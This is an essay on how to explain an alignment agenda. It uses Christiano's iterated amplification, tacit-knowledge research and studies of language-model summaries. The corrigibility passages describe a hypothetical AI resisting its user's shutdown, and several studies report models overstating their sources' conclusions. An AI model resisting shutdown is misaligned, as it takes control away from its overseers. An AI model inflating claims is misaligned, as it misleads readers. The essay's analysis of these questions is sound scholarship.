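# Explaining an Alignment Agenda So That Others Can Use It Without Its Author: Summaries, FAQs, Sequences and Released Code

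## What an explainer has to carry, and the example used throughout

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, and keep doing it as they become more capable. Much of this work takes the form of agendas, research programmes that each include a proposed approach to making AI safe, the open problems in its way, and the reasons someone has for expecting it to work. Many agendas begin with one person, the originator, who develops the approach over years in blog posts, papers and replies to comments. Anyone else who wants to judge the agenda or contribute to it must either ask the originator or rely on an explainer, meaning any document that restates the agenda for people who cannot ask. Transfer means passing the originator's understanding to readers, and it succeeds to the extent that they can then judge the agenda or contribute to it without the originator's help.

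Explaining an agenda to others often goes badly. One of the better-documented cases is iterated amplification, the agenda of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was at OpenAI when he co-wrote the first experimental paper on it. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), Chi Nguyen observed that people not working directly on the agenda were often confused about how to read it, and that nothing then available was both easy to understand and complete. Specialists had the same trouble. One of them had helped develop recursive reward modelling, a neighbouring proposal in which AI assistants help people judge the work of a more capable AI, and had consulted Christiano while writing it up. This researcher was "not entirely sure" how the two proposals related when asked in a public comment thread, listed five methods that looked like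 instances of amplification, and could not think of a method that wasn't one.

### Knowledge that stays off the page

Philosophers and sociologists of science call the missing part tacit knowledge, meaning what a practitioner knows and uses but has not written down, and perhaps cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from physical skills. A cyclist knows how to stay upright without being able to say how, and may ride well while holding an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi finds the same pattern in intellectual work. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. His explanation is that we attend to a whole (the ride,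 the diagnosis) by relying on particulars outside our attention, and that our performance suffers when we focus on them instead.

Teachers do teach skills, but Polanyi argues that any instruction leaves a gap the pupil has to bridge by intelligent effort, and that a pupil who bridges it has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. In a passage quoted in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, he says that an apprentice who watches a master at work can even pick up rules the master does not explicitly know. If the originator of an agenda follows rules like these without knowing them, someone writing an explainer will not learn them by interviewing the originator.

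To study tacit knowledge in laboratories, the sociologist Harry Collins traced how physicists learned to build the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a gas laser that runs at about ordinary air pressure (*The TEA Set*, 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anybody who had built the simple version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later conducted interviews at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. The laser appealed as a case partly because it either worked or didn't, which made success easy to recognise.

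Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several people had tried. He counted preprints and internal reports as written sources, along with journal articles. The laboratories that copied the device had all been in contact with a laboratory that already had one, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. The contact also had to be with someone who had built a laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

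Collins acknowledges that this does not prove print can never be enough, since a laboratory might always reinvent the device without reading anything. Secrecy also caused some of the failure. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, but never enough to let anyone else do it. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors, then changed the material of the electrodes. Collins did not yet know how that attempt would end.

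Secrecy cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the laboratories with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One of them passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Yet another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins restated the findings in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. In a passage reproduced on the course page *Collins*, he adds that the flow of knowledge was invisible, because scientists could not tell whether they had the expertise until they tried to build the laser. A reader who has just finished a clear explainer is in much the same position, unable to tell whether they can use the agenda until they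 try.

It is unclear how much of this applies to an agenda, which consists mostly of words. Collins thought that all knowledge has a tacit component, including algebra, where nobody writes down the full rules for when two x's mean the same thing. He still held this view in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), where he likened science to learning a language or a culture. But he also conceded that lasers were an unusually favourable case for his thesis, and that theoreticians in other studies did not report learning much outside formal channels. Applying his findings to alignment agendas is therefore an analogy, and nobody has done the kind of count for agendas that he did for lasers. The analogy is plausible here because Christiano, who originated the scheme, writes in *Iterated Amplification*, his curated collection of posts, that the intuitions behind it may be more important than the scheme itself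 and are considerably more informal. An explainer could describe the scheme correctly and still omit what he thinks may be the more important part.

### What a writer can and cannot recover

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines tacit knowledge as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or have not, put into formulas, diagrams or instructions. This definition leaves writers more to do, because it includes much that simply hasn't been written down. Collins distinguishes five kinds, which differ a good deal in how fully a writer can convey them.

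- Concealed knowledge is what the expert keeps back, or what a journal has no room for. With a willing originator and no page limit, a writer can get most of it by asking.
- Mismatched salience means that the expert does not realise the learner needs telling, while the learner does not know what to ask. An outsider who writes down every question that comes up, including the embarrassing ones, is working on this problem.
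- Ostensive knowledge needs pointing or demonstration. The nearest equivalents on paper are worked examples and, for a method that runs on a computer, the program.
- Unrecognised knowledge is what the expert does without knowing that it matters, like the transformer in one of the TEA lasers, whose electrical properties turned out to decide whether the device worked. It may come to light when someone else tries the method and fails.
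- Uncognised knowledge resembles a native speaker's grammar. People acquire it by long exposure, and Collins leaves open whether anyone will ever be able to spell it out.

The sapphire of the title shows how much effort it can take to pass on a skill when writing does not suffice. A Moscow group had claimed for about twenty years that sapphire crystals, once struck, ring for an extraordinarily long time, but Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurement. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of work the measurement succeeded. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. This is encouraging because someone other than the originators could now carry the skill to a new place, although he had first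 stood beside one of them at the bench.

### Three standards of transfer

Collins could tell which laboratories had acquired the knowledge by whether their lasers worked. An agenda that nobody has yet carried out has no such test, so it helps to ask which tasks, at three levels of difficulty, a reader can do after reading the explainer.

At the lowest level, the reader can restate the agenda by naming its parts, putting them in the right order and using the terms as the originator uses them. A good memory helps a lot with this. The people who "had all the particulars" of the TEA laser had presumably reached this level.

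Answering new questions as the originator would is harder. Questions that no document has answered distinguish readers who understand the reasons from those who have only learnt the wording. The developer of recursive reward modelling had read Christiano's work and discussed it with him, but still classed debate (a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge) as an instance of amplification. Christiano replied that debate does not fit the framework, although he expects that either both will work or neither will. Such questions test whether readers have absorbed the originator's views, not whether those views are true. For example, a reader who had perfectly absorbed the source laboratory's views on electrodes would have wrongly insisted on fine machining.

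The highest standard is that the reader can extend the agenda or build what it proposes without help. Collins's laboratories had to meet this standard, and it is the one that matters if the originator leaves the field, changes their mind or is too busy to reply.

Explainers come in several kinds, and nearly all of them exist for iterated amplification. LessWrong's *Iterated Amplification*, a topic page on the forum where much of the discussion took place, lists dozens of posts. Some are summaries, which retell the agenda in someone else's words. Ajeya Cotra's takes six minutes to read, while the site lists Nguyen's at 39. Alex Zhu wrote an FAQ, which takes the agenda question by question. Christiano's own collection is a sequence, a set of posts arranged for reading in order. Survey entries place an agenda among its rivals in a few paragraphs or a chapter, as CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*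 does within a textbook on AI safety. A reference implementation is a program released to show how to carry out a method. Collins notes that a procedure can become routine when it is packaged in "turnkey" form, which removes the need for tacit knowledge. A reference implementation therefore fits the three standards awkwardly, because someone who downloads and runs it may have built the thing without being able to answer any new questions about it.

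### Iterated amplification

Christiano's agenda is the main example because its explainers, the corrections to them and his own comments are all public. In *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, a newcomer notices that many of the agenda's posts date from 2018, and that a March 2021 article reads as though Christiano had found problems and moved on to a different approach. But the ideas are still in circulation, and alignment researchers were citing his post on corrigibility, discussed below, as recently as July 2026.

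Iterated amplification addresses a supervision problem. To train an AI on a task, someone has to show it good performance or judge its attempts, and for some tasks, such as setting economic policy, no human can do either well. Christiano described his answer most compactly in the comment thread on recursive reward modelling, where he called iterated amplification a very general framework for algorithms with two pieces. The first is an amplification procedure, which makes an agent more capable. The main candidates do this by splitting a task into parts and calling on the agent for each part separately. The second is a distillation procedure, which uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent. The output of each piece becomes the input of the other, and the loop starts from something already aligned, unless the amplification step can work from an arbitrary starting point.

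Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a concrete version in which a human, H, works with an AI, X. H receives a question, thinks of a smaller question that would help, asks X that question and reads the answer. After a fixed number of such exchanges, H answers the original question. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the whole team, which is H together with several copies of X. Then they train X to predict the team's answers in one step. H then works with the improved X, which makes the team better and gives X a better target to learn from. At first, X answers at random and can learn only what H knows without help.

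Something similar had already worked in Go. Christiano's post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* points out that DeepMind's program chose its moves by a slow search of 1,600 steps, and trained a fast network to predict what the search would choose. A better network then made the search stronger. An important difference is that Go has rules that determine who won, whereas nothing outside the loop in iterated amplification defines a good answer. The standard is set only by how H splits the questions and combines the replies.

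Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, one of which was to find where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. This question can be split in two: where is the item after 32 repetitions, and where does it end up after 32 more from there? The AI learned almost as fast as one that had the correct answers to train on. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a hand-written algorithm played the part of the human, and the three researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Most of the agenda rests on the assumption that they can.

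So far this concerns capability. The case for safety rests on three hopes, which Christiano listed in the same comment:

1. Amplification preserves alignment, or some similar property.
2. Distillation preserves alignment, provided that the expert is "smart enough" relative to the agent it is training.
3. Amplification produces agents that are smart enough in that sense.

He also expected at least one of the two procedures to end up containing almost all of the difficulty. They appealed to him because each looks easier, at least superficially, than the whole problem of training an aligned AI.

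### One round in numbers

Suppose that ability were a single number, which it is not, and that the AI starts at 10. A person working with several copies of it reaches 16. Training a new AI to imitate the team loses some of that, and the new AI comes out at 13. The round has gained 6 and lost 3, and the next one starts from 13. In general,

new ability = old ability + gain from amplification − loss from distillation,

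and the loop makes progress only while the gain exceeds the loss. Had distillation lost 6, the round would have ended where it began; had it lost 7, the AI would have come out worse than it went in. With a steady gain of 6 and loss of 3, ten rounds lead from 10 to 40. Nothing guarantees steadiness. If harder tasks are harder to split, so that the gain shrinks by 1 each round while the loss stays at 3, the AI goes from 10 to 13, 15 and 16 and then stops.

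The same figures illustrate the second and third hopes. The team supervising the training is at 16 and the AI it trains ends at 13, so on the simplest reading the supervisor remains more capable than the AI. This is why amplification has to come first in each round, and why a distillation step that somehow produced an AI at 20 would be a safety concern despite the gain in ability.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for what the loop would arrive at if it lost nothing and ran forever. In HCH, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he, too, had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. No work gets done if each Hugh merely passes his question along, but if each answers what he can and breaks up the rest, the questions get smaller on the way down and the answers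 come back up. If Hugh were a mathematician, one copy might ask for three lemmas, and the copy who receives the first might ask for three simpler ones. Nobody can build HCH, but it is a way to specify what a person would conclude with vastly more time and help. The definition doesn't always settle the answer, because when the chain of questions never ends, more than one pattern of answers satisfies it, and Christiano accepts that some of these could be bad.

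The remaining term is corrigibility, roughly an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct it and to keep them in control. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values, but other writers mean little more than respect for an off-switch. In *Corrigibility*, first published in 2017, Christiano deliberately uses the word as broadly as he can. His corrigible AI helps people find out whether they built the right system and fix it if they did not, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control of their resources.

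He needs the broad sense because small errors compound with repetition. Ten rounds contain twenty steps. If each step had an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all twenty did would be about 82 per cent, and it would keep falling with every further round. Christiano argues that a corrigible AI does not let errors accumulate in this way. Even if it has its overseer's preferences slightly wrong, it knows that the overseer would want the error corrected, so it tries to build a successor that gets them closer to right. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where others imagine a balance beam. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent alignment researcher, disagrees with him about whether the ravine exists, and Christiano grants that an AI which has merely learned to be corrigible could still fail in situations unlike its training. He warns at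 the start of the post that it rambles, and near the end he calls the argument "still not quite right and not at all formal", though he hopes it is getting closer to his real reasons for optimism.

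## Choosing who writes: the originator, a colleague, an outsider or a language model

Originators have the knowledge needed to explain their agendas, but many lack the time or skill to write it down. A colleague who talks to the originator regularly can write the explanation instead, or an outsider can write it from published material. Another option is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can summarise a long text quickly and for almost nothing.

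### Why originators leave the explaining undone

In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) treat explaining as a trade-off in which the more effort an author puts into explaining an idea, the less each reader needs to understand it. The author makes that effort once, whereas the readers' total effort grows with their number. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, estimated that saving one second for each of the 100,000 or more readers of his average blog post would save 30 hours altogether.

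Careful writing saves more time in a larger group whose members all need to follow one another's work. Suppose each researcher spends 10 hours writing up their own ideas and 5 hours understanding each colleague's. With 20 colleagues, each researcher spends 110 hours in total. If spending 20 hours on writing cut the reading to 3 hours per colleague, the total would fall to 80. With only two colleagues, the same change would raise the total from 20 hours to 26. A young field can therefore reasonably neglect explanation and then get into trouble as it grows. Olah and Carter use the term "research debt" for the explaining that nobody did and that makes more work for everyone later.

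In Olah and Carter's experience, researchers neglect explanation mainly because it isn't worth their while to divert energy from getting results. They doubt that researchers neglect it to make their results look difficult. Plenty of people would like to specialise in explaining, but they have no career path, and the field doesn't count their work as a research contribution. Olah and Carter also say that handing the job to people with less expertise wouldn't solve the problem, because a good explanation often transforms the idea, and this can take as much understanding as the original discovery.

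They also suggest that people who can't explain an idea well often don't understand it as well as they could. This gives originators a reason to write at least a first version themselves, since doing so tests their own thinking. It also leaves no intermediary to misreport them.

Olah and Carter called the remedy "research distillation". Alignment researchers took up the phrase, which is unrelated to the distillation training step in iterated amplification. On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, *Distillation & Pedagogy* (Raemon, 2020) quoted their essay and defined distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand.

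The best-known appeal for such writers in the field is John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* (2022). Wentworth, who originated the natural abstractions agenda, thinks that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at explaining their ideas to other people, and that even those who are reasonably good at it need a lot of time, which delays their next result. He used his own recent post, which argued that two ways of defining an abstraction were equivalent, as an example. It appeared about two months after he had worked out the rough mathematics, because explaining it took so long. He still didn't think the explanation was all that good, and he hadn't yet written a good post on why the result was interesting.

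### Working beside the researcher or from the outside

Wentworth asked for two kinds of specialist. An "adjunct" works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. He gave the example of Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of Christiano's and of another alignment researcher, Evan Hubinger. An "independent" writer works from other people's published research. His example was Rob Miles, who explains technical results and arguments on YouTube.

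A colleague's main advantage is being able to ask the originator questions. Olah and Carter note that some people have a much more developed version of an idea than they have shared publicly. A colleague can learn that version, which Collins would call concealed knowledge, in conversation. But access to the originator doesn't guarantee an accurate account. The developer of recursive reward modelling had consulted Christiano and still classed debate as a form of amplification. Colleagues also tend to share the originator's vocabulary, and may not notice which steps a newcomer is missing.

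An outsider such as Nguyen runs into those missing steps as any other reader would, and can write down the questions they raise. But an outsider who can't get an answer may fill the gap with a plausible guess, and neither the writer nor the reader will be able to tell.

For both roles, Wentworth thinks the skills in shortest supply include inventing examples while reading or discussing mathematics, and extracting the intuitive story behind an argument. The writer also has to convey that story clearly in words or drawings, and should do most of the work of communication so that the researcher can explain and the reader can understand without much effort. An adjunct has to produce decent pieces quickly, without too much perfectionism. Inventing examples is probably the most informative of these skills to test, because the writer can't have copied a correct new example from the source.

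Outsiders can start on their own by choosing some research, explaining it and showing the result to a funder. Adjuncts first need a researcher who is willing to work with them. Wentworth advises them to ask, which he says works surprisingly well, and to stress what the researcher stands to gain. Those who want to prove themselves before asking can explain some of the researcher's public work, or interview the researcher about one part of it and write that up. For a whole agenda, the interview looks like the best start, because the writer can ask some questions and both people learn what working together would be like.

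### What followed the call

Later in April 2022, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a contest with prizes of up to $2,500 for explaining a piece of alignment research (*Calling for Student Submissions*, 2022). Entrants had to make the research clearer and add a new example or application. The organiser listed three ways the contest might produce value, starting with recruiting computer-science students and ending with "potentially" producing useful explanations.

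One commenter worried that entries could seem good but contain subtle misunderstandings that only people in the field would catch. The organiser replied that at least one judge would be working on alignment full time. Five judges, all active in the field, ended up sharing 48 entries from 26 universities, and two judges scored each entry. The first prize went to an account of another of Wentworth's research programmes. Judges like these can catch mistakes about the subject, but they may still miss misreadings of what the originator meant unless they have worked with the originator.

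*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) described a more deliberate attempt, a six-week course. Groups of three or four people would spend two weeks learning what makes an explanation helpful and how to write one, a week understanding their source material, two weeks writing and a final week reviewing how it had gone. Wentworth had told the organisers to rebuild the course from scratch, and they thought his advice had made it much better. They admitted they were unsure what makes an explanation great. One applicant found the opening weeks too theoretical and suggested that participants write something short and get feedback on it in the first week.

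Someone who later reviewed *Call For Distillers* on the forum thought some of the writing that had appeared since was great, but a lot felt "kinda meh", and the reviewer now flinched at posts with "distillation" in the title. Explaining a subject is a reasonable way to learn it, so many of the writers were beginners, and their posts made the good ones harder to find. Wentworth had asked for people who would invest in the skill, but the reviewer complained that contests and training programmes don't "automatically produce dedicated distillers".

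Another critic argued that almost nobody knows how to write good explanations reliably, so encouragement and prize money would mostly produce mediocre ones. Wentworth broadly agreed. He said the call had been worth writing because it took him little effort, but he did not think it had addressed the main bottleneck.

He was more hopeful about spotting the few people who are good at it, because even less expert readers can judge whether an explanation works for them. The main trap he saw was the illusion of transparency, which here means thinking one has understood something when one hasn't. His remedy was to try to use what one thinks one has understood, as Collins's physicists did when they tried to build a laser. Anyone choosing a writer can apply this remedy early by asking candidates to work through a case that the originator's posts don't cover.

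### Language models as writers

Language models seem to get round the shortage of writers. In a *Nature* study, experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine preferred literature reviews by OpenScholar, a model designed for this work, to reviews by PhD students and postdocs, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026). Each of the model's summaries cost less than a penny.

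But readers' preferences can hide the fact that a summary claims more than its source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) set out to measure this fault in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models, including several versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Coders looked for three signs of it: a statement about a whole category where the source had described a limited group, a finding moved from the past tense to the present, and a recommendation where the source only described a result.

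In one case, a trial had found that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people over 26 weeks. A LLaMA model's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". Overall, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions.

For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with expert summaries from the journal *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio is easy to misread. If 20 in 100 expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 20 to 80, and multiplying them by 4.85 would give about 55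 in 100 for the models. That is under three times as many, although the paper's abstract describes the result as "nearly five times more likely".

The ten models differed a good deal. Summaries from three versions of Claude and from GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Instructing a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, which is awkward for anyone who plans to use a model carefully.

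In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. This is fair for summaries aimed at the general public, and Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can make science more accessible. The objection applies less to an explainer of an agenda, whose readers need to know how confident the originator is. Christiano, for example, only hopes that amplification preserves alignment. A summary that called this a property of amplification would be easy to read, but it would present an open problem as settled.

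### Do newer models still do it?

The 2026 studies discussed here broadly support this finding, although none repeats the same test. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) exammines seven systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. "Smoothing" means drawing a conclusion stronger or broader than the cited documents together can support. The systems' task is closer to explaining an agenda than summarising an abstract is, because the originator's views may be scattered over years of posts and comments that don't all agree.

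Their procedure takes each main conclusion in a report and uses two programs to search the cited documents, one for support and the other for qualifications and counter-evidence. A model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. In one example, a report judged one way of generating images more promising than another. A paper it cited reported that the first method won in human evaluation, but a table in the same paper showed it scoring lower on a different measure.

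The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading, varied widely across their four sets of questions:

- 23 to 32 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol
- 45 to 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5
- 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research

So the good result for Claude in 2025 may not apply to this kind of work, though the two studies measured different things. Singha Roy and colleagues also found that Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited, and that working through the full documents can reduce smoothing.

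All seven systems are automated, so their scores don't show whether a person would do better. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, of texts including popular science, news and legal documents. Human raters ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that raters who give only an overall preference can mix up fluency with content, which is a reason for caution about results like OpenScholar's.

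Two of their smaller findings are relevant to explainers. Models followed the source's order more closely than people, who reorganised the material. A writer combining many posts into one account must reorganise a great deal. People also added background knowledge. On the popular-science texts, a check against the source alone counted these additions as errors and scored the human summaries below the models' average, but their scores recovered when the check drew on outside knowledge.

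Outright invention seems rarer. In *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific papers, human evaluators judged that 91.7 per cent of machine-written statements of a paper's contributions were fully supported and that none were unsupported.

This evidence is indirect for alignment agendas. An agenda is mostly arguments, with few trial results, so two of the signs that Peters and Chin-Yee counted (the change of tense and the move from a limited group to a whole category) would seldom apply. These studies also scored texts and did not test what readers could do after reading them. Still, turning qualified claims into firm ones would especially damage an agenda like Christiano's, where the qualifications mark the open problems.

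A language model can reasonably write a first draft if it works from the full posts and a person then compares the strength of each claim with the original wording. Checking only that every claim has a source is not enough, because a claim can have a source and still be stronger or weaker than the original. A model also cannot recover what the originator never published unless someone interviews the originator and gives it the answers.

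## Establishing what the originator's words mean

A writer checking a claim against its original wording has to know what the original words meant. This is hard with Christiano's agenda because several of its main terms are ordinary English words used in special senses, and some changed meaning between posts without announcement.

The best record of the confusion is Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019). Dai had questioned Christiano about the agenda in long public threads and kept losing track of the answers. After reading one clarification, he had a strong feeling that Christiano had told him the same thing before, but he couldn't remember when. So he listed eleven points that he thought the discussions had mostly settled, with references to the relevant exchanges. He warned that he might still be confused about some of them. He also found listing resolved confusions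 less odd than summarising a debate in which he had taken part. Most of the entries concern vocabulary, though in one Dai corrects how summaries describe the distillation step.

### Alignment and preferences

When Christiano calls an AI aligned with someone, he means that it is trying to do what that person wants. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he imagines an AI that goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. He counts this AI as aligned, and would still do so if it overlooked a harmful side effect or built an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Other researchers were already using the word for the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe. Dai reports that Christiano eventually settled on "intent alignment" as the formal name for his narrower problem, but sometimes still shortens it.

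The difference affects how readers understand the first of Christiano's three hopes, that amplification preserves alignment. He hopes only that the AI produced by each round keeps trying to do what people want, and he leaves many errors of knowledge and judgement to other work. A reader who takes "alignment" in the wider sense would think he hopes each AI is safe in every respect, and might credit the agenda with solving more than it does, or reject it for not solving problems it wasn't meant to solve.

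"What that person wants" is also easy to misinterpret. Christiano usually uses "preferences" to mean what Dai glosses as "actual" preferences, such as those a person might arrive at after thinking for a long time with the help of AI assistants, rather than those we learn by asking people or watching what they choose. In the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), where much of this vocabulary came up, he calls his own kind "preferences-on-reflection" and the ordinary kind "preferences-as-elicited". He thinks this is the most important distinction to make clear. His corrigible AI is supposed to keep people in control, but people can't always tell whether they are in control, so their present opinion is a poor guide.

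The phrase "on reflection" is only an approximation. Christiano grants that someone might become selfish after long reflection, with values opposed to their current ones, and that perhaps no process of reflection would reveal a person's actual preferences. Readers who miss this special sense of "preferences" will assume the agenda describes a machine that does whatever its user currently asks, and will judge it on that basis.

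### Short-term and narrow preferences

Christiano also says that his AI would serve people's short-term preferences. Dai assumed that "short-term" meant "narrow", Christiano's word for an AI that learns a person's immediate subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. A narrow AI may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace their plan with a very different one. "Short-term" covers much more, and Christiano's example is an instruction to make the user money and then keep the user in control of the company and its profits.

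Suppose a woman asks an AI to book the cheapest flight to her sister's wedding, and the cheapest one leaves her 30 minutes to change planes. What the AI does depends on which preferences it serves:

- If it serves her preferences as elicited, it books that flight, and she may well miss the connection.
- A narrow value learner understands that she is trying to reach the wedding cheaply. It points out the short connection, which she would recognise as a mistake, and suggests the next cheapest flight.
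- If it serves her short-term preferences-on-reflection, it does what she would want done now if she could think about it for a long time with good advice. It might route her through another city because it has worked out that a strike is likely, and choose a ticket she can still cancel.
- An AI that pursued her long-term goals directly might decide that she would be happier living near her sister and start applying for jobs there.

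"Short-term" describes what the preference is about, here the booking, and "on reflection" describes how much thought it is based on. A reader who takes "short-term" to mean "narrow" would expect the second behaviour and conclude that the AI can barely improve on its user's own plan.

The researcher Abram Demski drew a different conclusion in the same thread. He objected that an AI that attends only to the near future will conclude that we want candy and junk food, since we like the taste and avoid them because of longer-term concerns. Christiano replied that he means preferences about what happens soon, and that these preferences depend largely on later consequences. On this reading, someone who turns down dessert for their health has a short-term preference against dessert. Another commenter listed six ways a preference could be "short" or "long", and Christiano said that his "short" covered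 only two of them.

Dai suspected that the vagueness hid a weakness in the argument. Christiano seemed to him to use "short-term" very narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe, and much more broadly when arguing that it could compete with unaligned AIs. Christiano thought he might have made such a slip, but said he would be surprised if it hid an important problem. He also said he did not use "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably.

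Dai answered by quoting Christiano's earlier Arbital post, *Act based agents*, which says that his proposals focus on users' short-term preferences and then discusses what makes them different under the heading "What is 'narrow' anyway?" Christiano conceded that he had used "narrow" in that post to mean what they were now calling "short-term", and apologised for the confusion. He had misremembered his own usage, and a writer who had relied on an interview with him would have recorded the mistake as fact.

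### Act-based agents and corrigibility

Christiano introduced the term "act-based" in the Arbital post for three kinds of learning system: one that takes the action its user would most approve of, one that takes the action the user would tell it to take, and the narrow value learner. He noted that all three have only as much foresight as the user. According to Dai, by 2019 most people used the term for an AI designed to satisfy someone's short-term preferences-on-reflection, even though nothing about that seems especially "act-based".

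A reader who applies the old sense to the newer discussions would conclude that the finished AI can't plan further ahead than its user and so would lose to any rival without that limit. Dai raised much the same worry. Christiano answered that the three systems are candidates for the distillation step, where they aren't meant to exceed their overseer's abilities. The AI that people finally use would learn from an even smarter AI. So the limit applies within each round, while the overseer becomes more capable from one round to the next.

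Dai had also taken "corrigible to X" to mean "based on X's short-term preferences". He now says that serving those preferences is a way to achieve corrigibility, because people probably want to be able to correct their AI. This can fail if the AI misjudges what its user would want after reflection, or if the user, on reflection, would not want a corrigible AI. In a separate entry he objects to the phrase "corrigible to the user", since the AI would also have to satisfy its developer and perhaps government agencies, and might not let the user modify most things about it.

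The confusion is worse because the word already had another meaning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had defined a corrigible AI as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Dai pointed out that an AI might resist its user's attempt to switch it off if it believed the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that whether such an AI is corrigible depends on what the user wants on reflection, and that people may want to enforce corrigibility anyway for robustness.

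Separating the two terms also showed Dai a gap in an argument. Christiano had said that corrigibility is relatively easy to learn. When Dai thought "corrigible" meant "satisfying short-term preferences-on-reflection", this seemed to imply that the AI would easily learn to satisfy those preferences. Once he knew the terms differed, he saw that this conclusion also required the AI to learn how the person would reflect and to identify the right person. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and said that getting this wrong seemed to be the main way people would fail. An explainer that treated the terms as synonyms would have made the argument look stronger than it is.

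### Stealing a strategy

The last entry concerns a term that Dai hadn't recognised as technical. Suppose that humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the rest. If the humans form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the future. This depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI could use, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of influence, which the group can later use for whatever it wants.

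Dai first took "strategy stealing" to mean that an aligned AI would watch its rival and copy it. He objected that the rival might have a plan that the aligned AI couldn't observe or understand. This would be a serious objection to the literal reading, but Christiano meant that the aligned AI would find its strategy by whatever procedure the rival had used. Dai suggested renaming the idea "strategy matching", then learned that "strategy stealing" was an established term in game theory for using a strategy that the other player could have used. The word "assumption" also misled him, because Christiano seemed to be setting a goal for research as well as assuming something for the sake of argument. Christiano said he would be happy to have a better name for the goal.

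Once people agree on what the assumption means, they can argue about whether it is true. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, a note on Dai's forum page, does this with a small game. Players A and B take turns, and on each turn a player can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button gives that player a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. Both value their own victory at 3 and a joint loss at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's at 0.

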